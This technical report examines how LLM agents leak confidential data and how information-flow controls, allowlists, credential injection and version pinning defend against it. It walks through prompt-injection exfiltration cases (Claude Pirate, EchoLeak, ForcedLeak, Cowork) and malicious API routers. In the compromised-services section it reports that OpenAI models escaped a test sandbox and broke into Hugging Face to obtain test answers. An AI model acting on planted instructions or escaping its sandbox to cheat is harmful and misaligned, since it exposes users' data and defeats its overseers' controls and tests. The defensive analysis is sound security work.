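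Zhou and colleagues' security results suggest that the policies now matter less for known attacks than for future ones. The four newer models they used (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5) all resisted all 105 attacks in the suite without any policies. The researchers then simulated the worst case, in which a model carries out any injection it reads. Up to 42% of injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attempts against each model succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed during these attacks, for example from 523 to 351 with Opus 4.7.

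Information-flow control makes agents less useful, partly because the planner is not given the rules and keeps proposing calls that the check blocks. Prudentia, a modified version of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, gives the model the labels and policies. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for a basic agent that requires approval before every consequential action. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the user overlooks an instruction that an attacker added to the email, the endorsement marks that instruction as trusted too.

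Other successors deal with missing or short-lived labels. *APPA* (2026) lets an operator add labels to tools gradually and tracks sources that don't have them yet. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead attaches labels to the entries in an agent's long-term memory. Without lasting labels, a support agent that remembers earlier cases could bring a note from one customer's record into another customer's session with nothing to show who may read it.

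### What the guarantee covers

FIDES can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Suppose the steps an agent took in a run were repeated with the same public data in the tools' storage at the start, but different non-public data. Explicit secrecy requires that the public data in storage at the end be the same as in the original run, whatever the non-public data was.

In other words, if the steps the agent actually took are replayed with different secrets, the public part must come out the same. If one of those steps copied a payment history into a public ticket, the replay would put a different history there, and the property would fail.

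The replay keeps the steps fixed, so it doesn't account for what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the support agent opens an identity-verification firm's public help page only when a customer is under fraud review. The request contains no customer data, and a policy that treats reading public pages as harmless would allow it. But the firm can see the visit in its web statistics and infer that a customer is under review. The model also leaves out timing and packet length. Somebody who sees only encrypted traffic might notice that the agent takes longer over customers under review, or writes them longer emails.

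*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) illustrates this gap with a test of FIDES. The system missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which information influenced an action only through the agent's control flow, meaning which steps the agent took. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios in which no information had propagated, as expected of a system that assumes the model uses everything it reads.

Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference would close the gap, because it compares everything an observer sees in the two cases, including which steps the agent took. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive. In practice, once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it could no longer call any tool that may write public data. The support agent, which reads a customer record in almost every case, could then hardly ever update the contractors' ticket.

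Explicit secrecy is more permissive, but a strict permitted-flow check would still refuse to send the ticket's status, because it derives from payment data that the contractors may not read. The company needs declassification, a deliberate exception that releases restricted data to more readers. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because they thought the right decision depends too much on the situation. Prudentia instead asks a person to approve the individual call. A company with thousands of tickets a day would probably want a standing rule that the four status words are safe to release.

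Such a rule must specify who may authorise the release as well as what the output looks like. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries almost no information, but it can determine whether the whole draft leaves the organisation.

### What the rule takes for granted

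The permitted-flow rule, *R* ⊆ *S*, depends on the accuracy of both sets. A mistake in *S* may be harmless. For example, Costa and colleagues infer an email's authorised readers from its address line, although more people may be entitled to read it, so at worst FIDES blocks some legitimate work. A mistake in *R* is more dangerous because the rule assumes that a channel's listed readers are its only readers. If outsiders can also read what arrives at an approved host, the check will approve a leak.

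FIDES also trusts the code of its tools. When postmark-mcp began copying emails to its developer, the developer would not have appeared in *R*, so the check would have passed every message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests effect contracts, which would list what each tool may read, what it may send and to whom. An updated contract might have revealed the change, but a hostile developer has no reason to update it.

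FIDES also assumes that an output's type reflects how much information the output can carry. It adds the type to the label and ranks types by that capacity, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from data that it would otherwise refuse. This is safe only if the assumption holds. The AgentDojo results don't test this assumption, because Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of that evaluation.

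The guarantee also requires every external effect to pass the policy check. In the formal model, an agent can affect the outside world only by calling tools. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot observe queries to the model, and by default FIDES does not check those queries. The support agent's prompts would therefore still carry customer records to the model provider and through any LLM API router on the way. As the paper notes, an operator could extend the check to queries. The operator would then have to either list the provider and the router as authorised readers or keep the records out of the prompts. The guarantee does not cover traffic that bypasses the check, such as a log upload or a name lookup.

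In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address the risk from the model provider by treating the cloud model as a possible attacker. In their system, TACIT, the model writes code without seeing the confidential files. The code receives each file in a wrapper, and the compiler accepts only side-effect-free operations on the file's contents. The code can therefore process a file but can't send it anywhere or show it to the cloud model. If the task needs a language model to read the file, a trusted local one can do it. This protection still depends on TACIT's permission system covering every safety-relevant effect, except for a few that TACIT contains at runtime.

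*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents in which the host keeps a registry of destinations and the sensitivity of the data each may receive. The model cannot declare a destination trusted. For some sensitive data, a person must also approve the release, and that approval is valid once, for that exact content and destination. The data keeps its label afterwards, so the next message needs its own approval. In scripted tests, none of the 119 effects that Agent libOS carried out was unauthorised, compared with 20 of 29 for a simple wrapper around the tools.

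Zhang nevertheless does not claim noninterference. The paper's threat model excludes what a model provider, tool server or person does with data after receiving it. The runtime also can't observe the effects of host code that bypasses it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, an integrity system meant to stop text that should serve only as evidence from choosing a recipient or marking an action as approved. A format check is not enough, because an attacker's address can be well formed. In all 192 of the paper's core test cases, a schema check alone let an unauthorised action through. CXI allows a value from untrusted text into a protected field only after trusted code has validated it and released it for that one field. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised action got past CXI, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

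CXI does not track who may read the data, so it would not by itself keep the fraud note out of a ticket comment. Santos-Grueiro warns that even CXI's integrity guarantee would fail if there were a route around the check, a wrongly classified field, an overly broad validator or a compromised runtime. Some of these mistakes are easy to make. An audit of CXI's own policies, covering 24 types of destination, found 18 problems, half of them high severity. The problems included approvals in free text and fields that accepted too much. No blocking problems remained in the tested policies after the audit, but a company that writes its own policies would need to repeat the audit.

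## Approved hosts that outsiders can also use

An allowlisted host can still let the wrong people read what the agent sends. Many hosts serve thousands of unrelated customers, and an attacker can open an account there as easily as the company can. If planted text causes the agent to send data to the attacker's account, the traffic goes only to an approved destination. Nobody has broken into the service, and it is working normally. In this case, premise 2 of the containment argument is true and premise 3 is false.

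### Six levels of approval

The ticket vendor in the running example probably uses the same servers for all its customers. The internet provider could approve the vendor at any of six levels.

| Level | What the company approves | Who else might receive data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Every host under the vendor's domain | Anyone who can get a host name there |
| Host | One server name | Any other customer who uses that server |
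| Path | One function on that server, such as updating a ticket | Any other customer who uses that function |
| Account | The company's own workspace | Anyone with access to the workspace |
| Resource | One ticket or project | Anyone who can open it |
| Final reader | The contractors on the job | Nobody, unless a contractor passes it on |

The levels are not nested, since a company can restrict the account without restricting the path. Confidentiality depends on who can read the data at its destination. A status can safely pass through a server that the vendor's other customers use, as long as only the right contractors can open the ticket. But a ticket in the company's own workspace leaks if someone has given it a public link.

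Most allowlists check only the domain or host, partly because of how web encryption works. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a widely used agent sandbox, explains that a program opening an encrypted connection first sends the host name unencrypted. The firewall checks this name against the allowlist and forwards the connection without decrypting it, so it can't read the path, account key or content that follow.

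Even the host name is not fully reliable, because the encrypted request contains a second host name that may differ from the first. If several sites share infrastructure and its operator accepts the mismatch, the request can reach a site the company never approved. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't block them by default.

A mediator that inspects tool calls can read the arguments before encryption. But code in a sandbox opens its own connections, and a firewall of this kind may be the only check on them.

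### Shared hosts

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews entries that companies often approve. One is a wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com`, which a developer might add because an agent needs a single storage bucket. Any Amazon customer can create a bucket under that domain, so the entry also approves an attacker's bucket. Wildcards for Microsoft's Azure storage and virtual machines have the same problem, because they don't check the exact host either.

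A company might approve `docs.google.com` so that its agent can read company documents. The same host serves Google Forms, and a form sends its owner whatever people submit. The allowlist doesn't check the path, which would distinguish forms from documents, or who owns the form. Letting the agent fetch pages but not post data would not be enough, because a request that appears only to fetch a form can also submit an answer.

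Coding agents usually need GitHub, which hosts code, and the npm registry, which hosts JavaScript packages. Anyone can publish on either, so an agent that follows planted instructions could upload confidential data there. The allowlist doesn't check whether the agent is uploading or downloading, or who owns the repository or package that receives an upload. On GitHub, the company would have to check who can read the repository as well as which account owns it, because an agent using the company's own account might still be able to create a public repository.

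A model provider's API is another shared host, and it is easy to overlook because the provider already receives the company's data. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed access to Anthropic's own API. *Claude Pirate*, a report on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that planted text in a document could make Claude upload a user's private data through the Files API, which stores files for later use. The upload used the attacker's API key, so files of up to 30 megabytes each went to the attacker's account. The network setting relied on the assumption that data sent to Anthropic would stay in the user's account, but nothing checked which account received it.

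Claude refused the planted instructions in many attempts, and these refusals were the only obstacle, because the network would have allowed every upload. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying that it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Five days later, the company confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and said that its process had gone wrong. Treating the flaw as a model safety issue affects the repair, since training Claude to refuse more often would leave the network setting unchanged. Embrace The Red proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

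The gap reappeared in Claude Cowork, a newer product that works with files on the user's computer. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack through the same approved API, using a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

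### Relays

A relay is an approved service that can be made to forward what it receives to an unapproved destination, so the attacker doesn't need to receive anything at the approved service. Many services can act as relays because they fetch web addresses for their users, for example to preview a link. If the address contains confidential data, whoever runs the server at that address receives the data.

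The best-known case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider's email could make Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's address. The browser would load the image automatically, sending out the data without the employee clicking anything.

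Microsoft had prepared for this with a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed external links, and a browser policy that allowed images only from a list of approved hosts. The researchers got past the classifier and the filter, but the browser policy still blocked their server. They then looked for approved hosts that would fetch an outside address, and found one function in SharePoint and one in Teams. The SharePoint function worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams function required nothing from the employee. In both cases the browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker. Nothing checked what the approved host would do with an address inside the request.

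The researchers' company, Aim Security, reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Microsoft said no customers were affected. According to Ravia, customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings, because Microsoft controlled the list.

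A year later, the same pattern appeared in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. It used Bing's image search as the relay, which fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The victim only had to click a link to a real Microsoft site. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

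Bing's hosts were already on the image list that Ravia published in 2025. Fixing the functions behind EchoLeak did not make the list safe, because other approved hosts could still fetch outside addresses. Checking every host on the list for functions that do this might have found the one in Bing, but it would be a lot of work, since the list has several dozen entries, many of them wildcards.

The Vercel Sandbox finding of October 2026 shows that an approved server can act as a relay even if it has no function that openly accepts web addresses. Servers use digital certificates to verify who they are dealing with, and checking a certificate can involve contacting another server. The security startup AIR found that a specially made certificate, sent to an approved server, could make that server contact one the attacker controlled. Confidential data could leave this way without the sandbox connecting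 to an unapproved host.

AIR's co-founder said that the leak was very hard to patch and that Vercel needed time to work out how (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak but could not rule it out. The leak is understandably hard to patch, because the connection that leaks the data starts at someone else's server, outside the firewall's control.

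Package proxies, which download software for machines that have no internet access, are relays by design. GitLab (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a test sandbox in July 2026 through a flaw in the only package proxy on its allowlist. Because of the flaw, the incident is close to a compromise, but one of the remedies also applies to uncompromised relays. GitLab recommends restricting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. A company can do this only for relays it runs, so it would not have helped with Teams or Bing.

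### Narrower entries and shorter access

The simplest fix is to replace a wildcard with the exact host the agent needs, though that entry will stop working and need updating if the service moves to a new host name. PromptArmor also suggests asking, before approving any host, whether an attacker could get their own address on it or have the agent submit data there with the attacker's key.

A narrower allowlist entry works for storage buckets that have their own host names, but it can't separate customers who share a host name, as all customers of GitHub and of Anthropic's API do.

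A company can also limit when the agent may reach a host. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends installing packages during a trusted setup phase and then removing access to the registry before generated code runs. If confidential data arrives only after that, it can't leave through the registry. An agent that later needs another package will have to stop or ask a person.

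NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that a person should approve every such exception separately, so that one approval does not cover all later connections. It also warns that people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Time limits do little to protect a support agent, since it has to update tickets while it holds customer records.

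### Rules for paths and methods

To check anything beyond the host name, the firewall must decrypt the traffic. It presents a certificate that it has issued in the destination's name, which the sandbox trusts, so the program's encrypted connection ends at the firewall. The firewall then reads the request and opens a second connection to the real server. Rules can allow one function and block another, or allow downloads and block uploads.

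Vercel decrypts only connections to hosts that have such rules. Its documentation warns that a rule matching one path only selects requests for special handling, such as adding a key. Requests that match no rule still reach the host, so an operator who wants to allow only one function must add a final rule that refuses everything else.

Decryption makes the firewall more sensitive, because it can read every password and customer record that passes through. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one precaution, creating a separate signing key for each sandbox and keeping the key outside it. Decryption can also break programs that use their own list of trusted certificates until someone configures them to accept the firewall's certificate.

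Path rules work well for relays when the function to block is known. A policy could allow ordinary images from Bing but block its image-search function. Path rules would also help against functions that return harmful content. Willison (2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT, whose browser policy allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube function could return code supplied by an outsider, and that code could read a user's private data and send it out. A rule allowing only the scripts ChatGPT needed would presumably have blocked that function. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

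However, browsers enforce path rules less strictly than firewalls can. As trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out, a browser policy ignores the path after a redirect, so a redirect can reach a part of an approved host that the rule was meant to exclude. The post suggests recording more than a host and path for each entry, including who owns the resource and whether a request may contain another web address. A mediator could then refuse a request to Bing that contained an unknown address.

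Inspecting requests this closely creates a privacy risk, because the logs may contain the security codes and email subjects that the attacker wanted. Inspection also misses whatever happens after the request. If Microsoft's server fetches an address, the customer's firewall detects at most the connection to Microsoft.

Path rules don't distinguish between accounts either. Blocking the Files API would have stopped the version of the attack on Claude that Embrace The Red demonstrated. But the researcher first considered sending the data through the ordinary chat function, which some agents need.

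Decryption may incidentally help against AIR's technique, because a certificate that the sandboxed program sends while setting up the encrypted connection will go to the firewall instead of the approved server. Decryption alone won't stop a certificate sent inside the request.

### Credentials for one account

A firewall that decrypts traffic can also control which account a request uses. The company keeps its account keys outside the sandbox, and the firewall attaches the right one to each outgoing request. Cloudflare and Vercel both offer this, mainly so that code in the sandbox can't steal the keys. According to Tuttle, Vercel's firewall can also replace a key already in a request, so an upload to a shared host with an attacker's key would land in the company's account instead of the attacker's. Embrace The Red proposed a similar fix for Claude.

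The key replacement has to apply to every request that reaches the host. In Vercel's system, a request that matches no rule keeps whatever key the sandboxed code supplied, which might be the attacker's. The firewall can restrict which Postgres host the sandbox reaches, but it can't replace keys on those connections.

Controlling the keys would not stop an agent from leaking data through a Google form, which accepts submissions without a key, or from publishing data through the company's own GitHub account. If the task doesn't involve writing code to GitHub, the company can reduce the second risk by giving the agent a key that can read repositories but not create them.

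Keeping all the keys in one component also makes a flaw in it more serious. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a vulnerability in Docker Sandboxes, which attaches keys in the same general way. After a change to a third-party package of agent settings, the component could send a key to a destination the developer had not approved. The flaw affected integrations with 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, until Docker released a patch on November 30, 2026.

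### Hosts tied to named programs

Some sandboxes let only particular programs connect to each approved host, so an unknown program cannot open its own connection. OpenShell, for example, can allow `git` to reach GitHub and `npm` to reach the package registry while blocking all other programs from both hosts.

Lasso Security tested OpenShell with the agent OpenClaw and extracted confidential data under the default configuration. According to NHI Mgmt Group, which analysed the research, a malicious package or repository could make approved programs send the data out. The approved programs are general tools. `git` uploads as well as downloads, and `node` runs any JavaScript it is given, so approving `node` amounts to approving every script the agent writes or installs.

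The restriction also takes work to set up, because the operator must know which programs need which hosts. Lasso's researchers had to add OpenAI's API to the configuration by hand before they could use OpenClaw with their own key. The restriction is more useful when the approved program does only one thing, such as a small client for updating tickets.

### What this means for the ticket system

Suppose the ticket vendor serves all its customers from one host, and the internet provider's allowlist contains that host. The support agent normally updates tickets through a tool that holds the company's key, and the model chooses only the ticket number and the status. Planted text can't redirect the update to another account, because the model can't choose the account.

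The sandbox where the agent adds up payments is a bigger risk if it uses the same allowlist. An attacker could open a trial workspace with the vendor and plant text that gets the agent to write a script that posts a payment history to that workspace. Replacing the key would prevent this, but the company can more easily give the sandbox no network connection, since adding up three months of payments doesn't require one.

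The company could limit the ticket tool to one host and one function, and use a key that can only change ticket statuses in the company's own workspace, if the vendor offers such keys. The mediator could also check that the ticket number matches the customer's case, so that the agent can't update someone else's ticket.

It is harder to check who will finally read the ticket. Somebody may have added an outside follower, created a public link, or connected the project to a chat service that reposts every update. The agent's request looks the same whether or not any of these ordinary features is on. The mediator could query the ticket system for the list of readers before each update and refuse the update if the list includes anyone unexpected. This check would need an extra request each time and a key that can read the sharing settings, and somebody could still change those settings a minute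 later. It would also depend on the vendor reporting every reader, including those who receive copies through a connected service.

An optional comment field could leak data if the ticket system fetches link previews, because a web address in a comment could then carry data to whoever runs the site. The tool could refuse comments that contain addresses, but then the agent couldn't link to a help page that a contractor needs. The company could instead ask the vendor to turn off previews for its workspace, which would keep the links but leave the company relying on a setting it doesn't control.

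## Approved services that are compromised

A compromised destination is an approved service whose operator has turned hostile or that an attacker has taken over. The company's allowlist entry and the traffic the company can see stay the same. A shared host, by contrast, can leak data while working as its owner intends.

These cases are easiest to sort by what changed after the approval, because each kind of change leaves its evidence in a different place.

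| What changed | Example | Where the change might show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's intent | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | In the code of the next version |
| The code, without the operator's consent | LiteLLM, March 2026 | In a release that doesn't match the public source code |
| The ownership of the name | ForcedLeak, September 2025 | In the domain's registration record |
| Control of the machine | OpenAI's package proxy, July 2026 | In unusual connections from the machine |

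The categories overlap. A firm's new owner may have different intentions and then change the code to suit them.

### postmark-mcp

postmark-mcp was a tool server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark maintains an official server with the same name on GitHub. According to the security firm Koi, an unrelated developer copied that code and published it on the npm package registry. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line, which put a hidden recipient on every email, so that the developer got a blind copy.

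If the internet provider's support agent had used this server, the model could have written a correct call and the mediator would have allowed it. The tool server would have added the hidden recipient and passed the message to Postmark, which would have delivered both copies. The model could not have detected the extra copy, because the tool's response correctly confirms that the email was sent.

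The copy also left by an approved route. The tool server didn't need to contact the developer's machine, since the email service would deliver to any address. A firewall around the tool server would have recorded only ordinary traffic to Postmark. The extra recipient would show up in the email logs, which Koi advises users to check.

Koi found the added line in the published package, so there is little doubt about what the server did. How many organisations and emails it affected is much less certain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. Koi calls this a guess. The figure of 300 may be too high because automated builds can download the same package many times, or too low because a weekly count leaves out earlier installations.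 Koi sells software that detects such changes, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

The developer's motive is unknown. They may have published fifteen clean versions to build trust first, or they may have changed their mind later. A background check would probably have found nothing in either case, because the developer used a real name and had a respectable record of other projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer did not reply and deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but existing copies kept working and copying emails.

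### Why an LLM API router sees everything

An email server receives only the emails, whereas an LLM API router receives every prompt, including the full customer record.

Companies use routers to reach several model providers through one account, to save money, or to get access in regions that a provider doesn't serve. To set one up, a developer replaces the model provider's address in the agent's settings with the router's. The agent's encrypted connection then ends at the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. Encryption protects the data from outsiders on both connections, but the router has to read the request to forward it.

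Routers can also buy access from other routers. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a chain in which a developer buys from a reseller, the reseller buys from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses a larger routing service that contacts the model's host. Each service in the chain can read the whole prompt, but the developer's allowlist contains only the reseller.

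A router that copies prompts leaves no trace in the traffic. A router can also change the model's response so that the agent receives a tool call the model did not generate. If that call uploads a file, data leaks even though the model provider returned a harmless response.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, a quarter of them designed to steal private data, and inserted them into the responses the agents received. None of the agents blocked any of the inserted calls, even in more restrictive settings. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to only read files, but that restriction is an instruction in the prompt, so the software around the model still ran the inserted call. Built-in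 reviews also failed, in part because the review requests went through the same router.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this behaviour in routers that people use. They bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. As Blake Crosley explains, they ran a sandboxed coding agent through each router, executed every tool call that came back and monitored the sandbox for suspicious connections and file changes. They also sent working keys to Amazon cloud accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers as bait, to see whether anybody would use them.

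| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertion behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Was followed by use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Was followed by theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers, or about 2%, injected malicious tool calls, and two of them used adaptive evasion. One injected nothing during its first 50 requests. The other injected calls only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A company that tested either router briefly might well have found nothing wrong. The number of routers that abused credentials in transit is 18 if the wallet case is added to the 17 involving Amazon keys.

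These rates come from a cheap and mostly unregulated part of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, most of the free ones were built on two open-source templates, and the study left out enterprise services. Even for paid routers of this kind, one case in 28 is weak evidence about the true rate. If the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, and the uncertainty is larger because it wasn't.

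The figure of 18 is also a minimum, because the study could detect the theft of a planted key only when somebody used it. It had no way to detect somebody reading a customer's payment history. It therefore gives no estimate of how many routers keep the prompts they forward, which is what the internet provider would most want to know. The use of a planted key also doesn't prove that the router's operator stole it, because an intruder in the router could have taken it.

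Liu and colleagues also showed how an honest router can expose its customers. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where router operators trade them, and strangers' traffic soon arrived on it, including more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. They then set up badly secured decoy routers. Other people's services began sending traffic through them, exposing 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The users of those services presumably didn't know, since a user configures only the first router in the chain. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval, so a malicious decoy could have run commands on the users' machines.

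In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. Four of the routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

The two results don't conflict. If 2% of all routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The samples also differ, because Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accept credit cards or PayPal. They sent simple, separate requests, with no credentials to steal or long agent session to hijack, so they advise against pooling their rates with Liu and colleagues' rates.

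Wu and colleagues also couldn't test whether the routers stored conversations. But they found that five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) than the official service did for the same request. The routers may have added hidden text to the prompts or counted tokens differently, and a customer can't tell which.

### The LiteLLM releases

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own router. LiteLLM, an open-source program for this, is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. On March 24, 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

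LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) provisionally traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI without changing the public source code. These versions searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain whose name resembled the project's own.

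Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM also seems to have allowed for a longer exposure, since it told anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check their machines. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one machine can download a package many times and some downloads come from tools that never run the code.

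The attacker stole credentials, not customer records. But a router holds the keys for every model provider a company uses and handles all the company's prompts, so an attacker who controlled the router's code could have taken the prompts too. A company that runs its own router is protected from a dishonest operator, but it still has to trust the people who write the router and everyone whose software they use to publish it.

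### A lapsed domain and a captured machine

A domain on an allowlist stays approved even if its owner changes. The ForcedLeak attack, disclosed by the security firm Noma in September 2025, exploited this in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Salesforce let pages in the product load content only from a list of trusted domains, but the registration of one of those domains had expired. Noma's researchers bought the domain for about five dollars and planted text in a public sales enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent produced an image link that sent customer data to the researchers' domain.

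A model that could resist planted text would have stopped the Salesforce attack, but not the postmark-mcp one. Encryption would not have revealed the change of ownership, because the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it. Salesforce recovered the domain and started restricting the addresses its agents can send output to.

An attacker can also take over an approved machine without changing its owner or its official code. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test sandbox in July 2026 did this to the sandbox's package proxy. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models, which were taking a test of hacking skills, used a previously unknown flaw and moved from the proxy to a machine with internet access. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the test answers. The incident shows that whoever controls an approved machine can reach whatever that machine can reach, although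 it is not an example of a leak from a well-behaved agent, since the models were trying to cheat. The proxy's vendor has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

### Pinning versions and approving changes

The simplest protection against a bad update is not to install it automatically. Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. A lock file also records a cryptographic hash of each package and its dependencies, so that the installer rejects a file with different contents.

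Pinning versions would have protected against both package attacks. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would never have run the extra line. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image, which pins its dependencies, was unaffected.

Many users don't pin LiteLLM to a specific version, though. Downloads of the malicious versions averaged nearly 800 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. PyPI compared the two rates and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A company could therefore have installed one through another package, without choosing to use LiteLLM.

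A pinned version can be malicious. Anyone who installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the hidden recipient indefinitely. Pinned versions also go out of date. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. But according to Blake Crosley, every final release before August 9 had a flaw that let anyone with an account on the router make it send the company's provider keys to a server of their choice. A company that followed the March advice and never updated would have avoided the March key theft but remained exposed to this flaw.

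PyPI recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid the LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first. Security researchers do scan new packages, but as more companies wait, fewer are left to find problems by accident. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which some popular update tools make by default.

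A company can also review each new version before approving it. This would have been easy for postmark-mcp, where the update changed one line. Reading every change to a large program like LiteLLM is a lot of work. However, automatically comparing each package with the project's public source code would have exposed both attacks, because the hidden recipient wasn't in Postmark's official code and the credential stealer wasn't in LiteLLM's.

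These methods work only for software that the company installs. If a vendor hosts the email tool server, the vendor can change the code at any time, and the company has no version number to pin. The company can ask the vendor to announce changes. It can also repeat its approval review when the vendor's ownership, a domain's registration or a tool's description changes, or when a tool's schema gains a field. A vendor that secretly copied emails would not trigger any of these reviews.

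Regularly checking domain registration records would catch most lapses. Removing unused entries would be even easier, and an expired domain is likely to be among them.

### Sending less data

Sending the service less data helps however an attacker compromises it. The support agent could send an email asking the customer to log in to see their refund decision, without giving the amount or the reason. An attacker who controlled the email server would still learn the customer's email address and that they had asked for a refund. Customers would find having to log in less convenient, and emails that ask people to log in look a lot like phishing.

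Sending less to a router is harder, because the model needs the data to do its work. The harness can leave out fields that the task doesn't require. It can also replace names and account numbers with placeholders and restore the originals in the response. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, caution that rewriting text in transit can break an agent's tool calls, for example if a tool needs the real account number and receives the placeholder.

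The company could also bypass the router and connect directly to the model provider. That would remove one party that can read every prompt, or several if the router was part of a chain. The company would lose the convenience of a single account and would have to handle outages and price differences between providers itself.

### Limiting what the service can reach

If the company runs the service on its own machines, it can limit which servers the service connects to. A router, for example, needs to contact only the model providers. With that limit, the malicious LiteLLM versions could still have collected the secrets on the machine, but they could not have uploaded them to the attackers' domain.

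The same restriction would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the hidden copies left through Postmark, the one service the tool server had to contact. The check would have had to come after the tool server, for example in a small proxy that compares each outgoing email with the call the mediator approved and rejects any additional recipient. The company would have to build, maintain and trust this proxy.

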